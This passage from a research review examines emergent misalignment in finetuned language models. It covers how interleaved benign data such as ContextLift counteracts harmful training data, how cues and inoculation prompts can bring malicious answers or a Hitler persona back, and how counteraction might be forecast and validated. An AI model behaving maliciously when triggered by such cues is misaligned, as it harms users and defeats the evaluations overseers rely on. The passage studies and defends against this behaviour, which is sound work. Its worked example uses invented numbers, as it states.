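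The exact copies are a filler control for the last two rows because they have the same requests, answers and number of examples. For medicine, ContextLift's counteraction relative to this control is 46.3 points. Each condition had three seeds, and on every dataset the worst ContextLift run was better than the best run with generic data. The finetuned model still gave misaligned answers to new medical questions 98.6% of the time, so the narrow harm remained, as in the linear model.

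This advantage does not show up on the standard questions, which are asked without a cue. On those, the medical model had a rate of 6.0% with ContextLift and 5.6% with generic data, which gives no reason to choose ContextLift even though it protects far better under a cue.

Longer prompts alone don't explain the cue's effect. With generic benign data, an everyday sentence of the same kind, such as one about sorting recipe cards, gave rates of 1.1% for security and 1.7% for law. For medicine the rate was 11.7%, about double the rate without a cue, so the extra sentence may matter somewhat there. (The comparison is rough because the questions without cues also came in other formats.)

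ContextLift helped just as much when most of the data was already harmless. In a set of 600 harmful examples and 5,400 ordinary conversations, the rate with the medical cue was 22.0%. Adding 1,200 generic examples lowered it to 18.3%, while ContextLift lowered it to 4.1%. Only 31 to 77 of the 600 altered copies contained a situation from a harmful example.

Some of the misalignment under a cue is really narrow harm. For example, a user who mentions stomach pain and then says "hey I feel bored" may get bad advice about the pain. With ContextLift, 90% of the medical answers that were still misaligned responded to the cue instead of the question. Mai and Kaczér had their judge pick out the prompts that could not be read as requests for medical advice. The misalignment rate on those prompts was 52.4% with generic data and 10.6% with ContextLift. Ambiguous prompts therefore don't fully explain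 the difference, but the figures come from one model and one judge.

### Inoculation prompting and what brings the behaviour back

Inoculation prompting changes the harmful dataset instead of adding a benign one. It gives every harmful training example a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that calls for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This is meant to teach the model to behave badly only when told to. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, it lowered medical misalignment from 19.8% to 9.8% on the 7B model and from 35.4% to 5.8% on the 32B model.

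The training prompt can then become a cue for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt and tested it with other system prompts. Harmless prompts, including an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking", also brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

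Prompts with the opposite meaning can work too. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 that answered personal questions as Hitler would, in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated these claims in nine of ten runs when the test had no system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

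A forecast based on what the prompts mean would have got that last result wrong. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, another ICML abstract, reports that similar wording predicts only part of the effect, and that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back when its activations resemble those of the training context. This could explain the result with opposite instructions, if the hidden states for "adopt" and "never adopt" reflect the shared subject more than the negation. The abstract gives no correlation or error rate, so it's unclear how much the activations add to a simple comparison of words.

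The training prompt doesn't have to describe the bad behaviour. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that strange system prompts also confined misbehaviour, either to the subject of the training data or to conversations in which the prompt was present. This fits the explanation in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that the model can easily associate the behaviour with the prompt, so there is less pressure to learn a general version. That work also examines a simpler predictor, which is how strongly a prompt elicits the bad behaviour before finetuning. This predicts fairly well how effective the prompt will be as an inoculation, but it doesn't explain every result.

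Besides similarity to the training prompt, the model's initial loss on the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When the model later received the same prompt with the standard questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if the false training answers came from another model, compared with 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment rose with the model's initial loss on the training answers.

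### Testing the idea that benign data protects where it resembles the prompt

Together, these results suggest the hypothesis that benign data protects on a test prompt if the model represents that prompt similarly to some of the benign prompts. Harm should then return on prompts that resemble the harmful data but nothing in the benign data. Other work supports the part about harmful data, including the finding that malice falls with a prompt's distance from the centroid of the harmful prompts. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* similarly reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts share a functional structure.

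The hypothesis correctly predicts that a cue will often bring misalignment back after generic interleaving. But it has trouble with several other results.

Situations copied from everyday conversations have little in common with medical or legal ones, yet they accounted for 73% to 83% of ContextLift's improvement over the exact copies. If resemblance is what matters, it must be mostly in structure, with a sentence about the user followed by an unrelated request. The altered copies may instead teach the model to ignore an opening sentence and answer the question. That would prevent bad advice about the cue without changing how the model generally responds to medical subjects.

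The fish recipe results partly support this second explanation. In the marine questions, the cue is part of the question and the model can't ignore it. Mai and Kaczér repeated the recipe experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and found 17.8% misalignment under the marine cue. ContextLift reduced it to 1.7%, but generic benign data did equally well at 1.8%. When the cue was a separate sentence about cooking, ContextLift did clearly better, at 2.9% compared with 10.0% for generic benign data. The marine rates may be too low to show a difference.

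The cooking sentence is a separate problem for the hypothesis. Four fifths of the training recipes were harmless, so benign data covered cooking thoroughly, while fish appeared only with poison. The linear model would therefore give fish a weight of 1 and cooking a weight of 0. Yet before any extra benign data was added, the cooking sentence led to more misalignment (25.3%) than the marine cue did. The harmless recipes may have prevented misalignment only on requests for recipes, not on other questions from someone who is cooking. If so, benign data has to match the test prompt's combination of context and request, and similarity to an overall centroid could easily fail to capture that match.

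Training order matters in a way the hypothesis doesn't capture. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. With the code-like instruction, the model then gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, though this was still about ten times the rate without the instruction. Mixing chat with the code instead had left the rate with the instruction at 22% or more. The later chat removed nearly all of the conditional harm even though none of it resembled code, which looks like ordinary forgetting.

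Benign data that is unlike the test prompts can also protect, by correcting the harmful examples. Epifano's medical corrections worked better than chat data, although chat presumably resembles general questions more closely. A forecast would therefore need to measure B's similarity to both A and the test prompts, and whether B's answers conflict with A's.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that interleaving self-reports, in which the model describes itself, protected better than interleaving ordinary benign data. Combined with inoculation prompting, the self-reports also reduced the spread of misalignment to other system prompts. This could count against the hypothesis, because self-reports have little to do with most subjects. But some of the standard questions are about what the model wishes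 for or really thinks, so self-reports may cover those questions better than ordinary chat.

Comparing hidden states before finetuning cannot explain differences between seeds. After inoculation against the Hitler persona, the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back 0% of the time in some runs and up to 90% in others. The starting model, data and test prompt were the same in every run, so any predictor computed from them would have given every run the same forecast.

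ContextLift's results would allow a direct test of the hypothesis without new finetuning. Mai and Kaczér measured the effects of exact copies, copies with everyday situations, and copies with medical situations from the harmful set, but didn't compare how the model represents them. If similarity explains the protection, the original model's hidden states for the cued medical questions should be far from those for the exact copies, much closer to those for the everyday copies, and closest to those for the medical copies. If the everyday copies are nearly as far away as the exact copies, something other than similarity reduced the rate from 59.1% to 22.3%.

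## Making and validating a forecast for a new pair

Nobody seems to have published a complete test in which researchers predict from hidden states how much one dataset will counteract another, record the prediction, and then train on the mixture alongside a filler control. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tested separately, so a team would need to check the full procedure on its own data.

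### The procedure

1. Choose the trait, the mixing proportions, the filler and the test prompts. A specific trait such as malice is better than overall misalignment, because Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. The prompts should include general questions, the same questions with a cue from A's subject, and new questions on that subject. The cued questions are needed because, as Mai and Kaczér found, general questions alone can miss most of the remaining harm.
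2. Train the model briefly on A, and use the resulting model for the next two steps. Chat data may have almost no effect on a model that already answers kindly.
3. Compare the hidden states of the test prompts with those of the prompts in B and in the filler. This similarity helps to predict the size of each dataset's effect.
4. Compute the projection differences of B and the filler along the trait direction, which predict the sign. As a check, compare their gradients with the gradient for malicious answers minus the gradient for kind ones.
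5. Record the forecast, its uncertainty and every setting used to make it.
6. Train a few small probe runs, and revise the forecast.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Dataset A contains the harmful medical answers, dataset B is ordinary helpful chat, and each mixture is half A. Subtracting the "push" with B from the push with filler, using the untested formula from the section on traits, gives

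$$C(x) \approx c\, w_B \left[s_F(x)\, p_F - s_B(x)\, p_B\right]$$

Here $s$ is a dataset's similarity to test prompt $x$, $p$ is the dataset's projection difference, and $w_B$ is 0.5. After a short run on A, $p$ is −2.0 for B and −0.8 for the filler. On earlier pairs, each unit corresponded to $c$ = 20 percentage points of misalignment, and forecast errors had a standard deviation of 6 points.

| Test prompts | Similarity to B | Similarity to filler | Forecast counteraction | Chance that it is above zero |
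|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12 points | 98% |
| General questions with a health cue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 points | 79% |
| New medical questions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 point | 58% |

For general questions, the calculation is 20 × 0.5 × (−0.4 + 1.6) = 12. The last column assumes that errors are normally distributed around zero. An 80% interval extends about 8 points either way, so the forecast for general questions is 4 to 20 points.

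Suppose the team is also considering dataset D, forum chat on the same subjects as B but with contemptuous replies. Its prompts also have a similarity of 0.8 to the general questions, so a forecast from topic alone would again be 12 points of protection. But D's projection difference is +0.5, which changes the forecast to 20 × 0.5 × (−0.4 − 0.4) = −8, meaning that D would make the model more malicious than filler does.

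The team should record −8, because topic similarity doesn't indicate the direction of the effect. The 20-point gap between the two methods is also a good reason to test D early. The malice direction might partly encode rudeness, so it would help to rewrite some of D's replies politely without changing their content, then measure the projection again.

For the probe runs, the team trains on 1,000 examples instead of 6,000, with three seeds each for A with filler, A with B, and A with D. Together, the nine runs take as much training as 1.5 full runs. On general questions, the misalignment rates are 14% with filler, 4% with B, and 17% with D, so the measured counteraction is 10 points for B and −3 for D. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, including an allowance for the difference between short and full runs. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives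 the original forecast a weight of 9/(36 + 9) = 0.2 and the probe result a weight of 0.8.

| Dataset | Original forecast | Probe result | Revised forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 10 | 10.4 | 7 to 14 |
| D | −8 | −3 | −4.0 | −7 to −1 |

With the health cue, the rates are 30% with filler and 26% with B, so B leaves most of the harm in place. The team could then add benign answers in medical contexts and make a new forecast for that version of B.

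A short run can fail to show counteraction because A has not yet had much effect. If the rate with filler is close to the original model's, the probe runs need to be longer.

### First-order estimates

Teams with many datasets may want to estimate training outcomes without running every mixture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, first finetune a model on all the datasets together, which gives weights $\theta^*$. They then treat the model's output on each example $s$ as a linear function of the weights:

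$$h_\theta(s) \approx h_{\theta^*}(s) + \nabla h_{\theta^*}(s) \cdot (\theta - \theta^*)$$

The outputs and gradients only need to be computed once. For any subset of the datasets, a regression then finds the weights that minimize the approximate loss on that subset. Random projection shrinks each gradient to about 100 numbers, so each regression takes less than two seconds on an ordinary processor.

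The regression is more informative about counteraction than the single-step gradient formula, in which A cancels out. It lets the errors on B change as training on A changes the weights, so it can represent an interaction between A and B. It still assumes that the gradients of the outputs stay fixed.

The headline result is a 30-fold speedup with 1% error. Speedups in individual experiments ranged from 17.6 to 44.8 times, compared with finetuning on every subset a search would try. The error is the average squared relative error in the loss, so 1% would mean a typical error of about 10%. For Llama-3-8B on the Alpaca instruction data, it was 0.00027, or a typical error of about 1.6%. That is accurate, but adding B might change the loss on malicious answers by less than 1.6%. The estimate is also of the loss rather than the misalignment rate.

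Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a test that resembles the problem of identical prompts with opposite answers. They made 20 groups of addition problems, ten with correct answers and ten with random digits, and estimated how useful each group would be for training GPT-2. The estimates separated the correct groups from the random ones more clearly than similarity of text, features or gradients did. In another experiment, with 38 kinds of Alpaca instruction, the cosine between two tasks' average gradients had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after training on both.

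*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, skipped the initial training and computed the gradients at the original weights. Its estimates of test accuracy had a relative error below 5% and took 105 times less computation than finetuning, but their correlation with the true results was at most 0.6. Estimates can have low error and still rank mixtures poorly when the true accuracies are close together. For example, if they all lie between 78% and 82%, guessing 80% every time gives a relative error below 3% but cannot rank the mixtures.

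### Merging separately trained models

Another shortcut is to finetune one model on each dataset and average the weights to imitate a mixture:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, explain why this can work. Merged and mixed training agree to first order, and differ only in how one dataset's steps change the gradient of the other. For a half-and-half mixture, their expansions imply that

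$$\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_{\text{merge}} \approx -\frac{(\eta T)^2}{8}\,(H_A - H_B)(g_A - g_B)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $H$ describes how a dataset's gradient changes as the weights move. The gap is zero if the datasets have the same gradient. It can be large if they differ in both gradient and curvature, so merging may be least accurate for the pairs where a forecast matters most.

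For example, this could hide counteraction in a model with one weight $w$ that starts at 0. Dataset A has the loss $(w-1)^2/2$, so training on it moves the weight to 1. Dataset B has the loss $w^2/2$, so training on B alone leaves the weight at 0. The filler has no gradient.

| Method | A with filler | A with B | Counteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the mixture until it converges | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
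| Merging separately trained models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First-order regression | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither B nor the filler changes the model on its own, so merging A with either one only halves A's effect. But B would counteract A during real training. Kaczér and colleagues found this kind of protection when they mixed harmful data with the original model's own answers, which would barely change that model if it were trained on them alone. Merging would probably miss much of this protection.

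Tests on ordinary skills are more encouraging. In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on every combination of six datasets and compared the results with those of merged models. Across language tasks, the merged models' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with the finetuned models' scores, compared with 0.17 for the cosine similarity of embeddings. The mixtures chosen by merging scored an average of 0.489 after finetuning, compared with 0.403 for training on all the datasets and 0.512 for the best mixture on validation data. Mixtures chosen by similarity scored 0.394, even though the paper reported the best of six similarity measures.

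Later tests used much more training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the scores of merged and trained models across 12 mixtures in mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and finetuning. They use merging only to rank mixtures, because the merged models' scores differ from the trained models' scores by a fairly consistent amount. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, trained 96 reference models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on different pretraining mixtures. Merging predicted the order of these models with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was only 0.59 among the best quarter of them.

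Merged models can also look safer than models trained on the mixture. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reports that one merging method reduced harm by 10.4% more than mixing safety and general data did. In four of Tao and colleagues' eight image tasks, finetuning on any mixture made the model worse than the original, while merging caused much less damage and sometimes none. In *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), merged models outperformed joint training by up to 9.3 points on some tasks and did slightly worse on others. A merged model's low misalignment rate is therefore not reliable evidence that the mixture is safe.

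The separately trained models can also show how the datasets affect one another. In *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025) test each model on the other dataset's answers and average the two results. Averaging makes the score symmetric, so a team looking for one-way effects should keep the two results separate.

### Comparing the costs

The amount of training saved depends on how many mixtures the team wants to test. The table gives training as a number of full runs of equal length, with one seed and one filler. The second column covers all 78 pairs of 13 datasets at five proportions, with a filler control for each dataset and proportion.

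| Method | One pair, one proportion | 78 pairs, five proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs | 2 | 455 |
| Probe runs with a sixth of the data | 0.3 | 76 |
| Merging | 3 | 14 |
| First-order estimates with initial training | 3, plus a gradient pass | 14, plus a gradient pass |

For a single pair, probe runs are a better choice than merging. Merging needs separate models for A, B and the filler, so it takes more training than the experiment it is supposed to replace. With many pairs and proportions, merging or first-order estimates could first narrow down which ones to probe.

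Scoring takes computation too. Li, Zhao and colleagues needed 46 GPU-hours to train a model on two billion tokens and 0.3 to test it, so testing added little to the total. Finetuning on 6,000 examples is much shorter, and measuring a misalignment rate requires hundreds of generated answers and a judge to grade them, so scoring 455 merged models could take longer than training the 14 components.

Probe runs can still be practical when the datasets' effects are roughly additive. Siboni and Rostami estimated their transfer map for a 32-billion-parameter model from 24 runs in about 22 GPU-hours. *FastMix* (2026) reports about 116 and 117 GPU-hours for two methods that each trained 64 probe models to choose finetuning data for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, compared with 2.2 for a search using gradients. However, that search looks for a good mixture and doesn't measure how much one dataset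 counteracts another.

### Judging a predictor

A predictor needs testing on pairs of datasets it hasn't seen. If only some examples from A and B are held out, the predictor could learn to identify the two datasets and memorise how they interact. If the whole pair is held out in both orders, the predictor is still fitted on other pairs that include A or B. With 13 datasets there are 13 × 12 = 156 ordered pairs, and 44 of the 154 that remain include one of the two. A stricter test removes those 44 as well, which leaves 110 for fitting.

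The 156 results also contain much less information than 156 independent ones. Suppose each result is the sum of a source effect with a standard deviation of 6 points and a separate pair effect with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the average result is then

$$\frac{6^2}{13} + \frac{3^2}{156} \approx 2.8$$

This gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Treating the pairs as independent would give a variance of (36 + 9)/156 = 0.29, or a standard error of 0.5. In this example, 156 pairs provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. Siboni and Rostami call the intervals in their prediction tests descriptive for a similar reason. Their tests reuse the same targets and models.

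Choosing the layer after seeing the results can make a useless predictor look good. Someone guessing the signs of ten independent effects at random has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If eight layers each amount to a separate set of random guesses, the best one has a 36% chance of getting at least eight right. Correlations are inflated too. With 12 pairs and no real relationship, the best of eight independent layers would have a correlation of about 0.4 on average. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the inflation from eight real layers would be smaller, but most models have many more than eight.

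Fitting a predictor's scale after seeing the results also gives it an unfair advantage. In Siboni and Rostami's test, predicting the same number for every mixture, with the best number chosen in hindsight, gave an error 23% lower than predicting no effect. Their recorded forecasts had a lower error than that. The forecasts were also more accurate than a separate constant for each target. After subtracting each target's average, their error was 0.79 points, compared with 2.26 for the constants, so they captured more than which targets were easy to improve.

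A test can overstate a predictor's accuracy if even one choice in the method was made using the test tasks. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, predicted how quickly a model would learn each of 30 tasks from the gradients of 32 examples. They fitted the predictor on 29 tasks at a time and tested it on the remaining one. But they had compared five cutoffs on the same tasks before choosing to use the 10% of examples on which the model was least confident. The rank correlation of 0.675 may therefore be somewhat too high, and testing on new tasks would show by how much.

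Forecasts can correlate perfectly with the results and still get every sign wrong, as when the forecasts are 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and the results are −8, −6, −4 and −2. Sign accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the same sign, because one sign may be more common. Li, Zhang and colleagues finetuned Llama-3-8B on pairs of ten language tasks. Of the 45 pairs, 27 did worse than single-task training under LoRA and 20 did under full finetuning, so always predicting harm would have been right 60% and 44% of the time, respectively. Very small effects should count as unclear, since their measured sign may be due to noise.

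A predictor also needs to beat simple alternatives on the same pairs:

- No effect means predicting that the mixture will have the same misalignment rate as A alone.
- Dilution only means predicting the rate of A with filler. In the invented example used to define counteraction, this baseline misses by 14 points and "no effect" misses by 26.
- Text-embedding similarity shows whether hidden states add anything to a comparison of subject matter.
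- A language model can read samples of both datasets and make its own forecast.

The last baseline could fail on data that looks harmless. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* describes misalignment spreading through seemingly benign data written by a harmful model. Including a few such datasets in the test would show whether measurements on the model detect something a reader would miss.

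### Signs that a forecast is unreliable

If the projection is positive at some layers and negative at others, the forecast of the sign has little support. Averaging over a range of layers chosen in advance is safer than picking one, but if the layers disagree strongly, the forecast needs a wider interval and an early probe run. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) illustrates how much one can miss by relying on a single layer. It penalizes a fixed set of features at one layer during harmful finetuning, which suppressed misalignment at first. With more training the misalignment returned, apparently through features outside the fixed set, at that layer or earlier ones.

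A forecast may also reflect the topic of the prompts instead of the trait. One way to check is to keep A's prompts but replace the harmful answers with correct ones. If the forecast hardly changes, the method is measuring topic and can't predict the sign.

Length needs a similar check because the length of the answers (as in *An Emergent Mirage*) or of the test prompts (as in *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*) can change both the outcome and the forecast. This check involves matching answer lengths across B and the filler, recomputing the forecast, and testing the trained models on both short and long prompts.

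If writing the same content as code rather than ordinary advice reverses the forecast, the team should treat the two formats as separate datasets. Li and colleagues found that such rewriting changed misalignment substantially, so averaging the two forecasts could give a number that is wrong for both. The team should also retest a trait direction extracted from one format before using it on the other.

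Training order can matter even when the examples are identical, so a forecast for a shuffled mixture shouldn't be used for a schedule that trains on A and then B. If the team hasn't chosen the order, it should include both schedules in the probe runs and forecast each separately.

When the result changes sign between seeds, running more seeds gives a better estimate of how often B protects, but there may be no single answer. If B reduces malice in seven of ten runs and increases it in three, a useful forecast would give about a 70% chance of protection, along with the size of the increase in the bad runs. A team that plans to release one trained model would still have to test that model.
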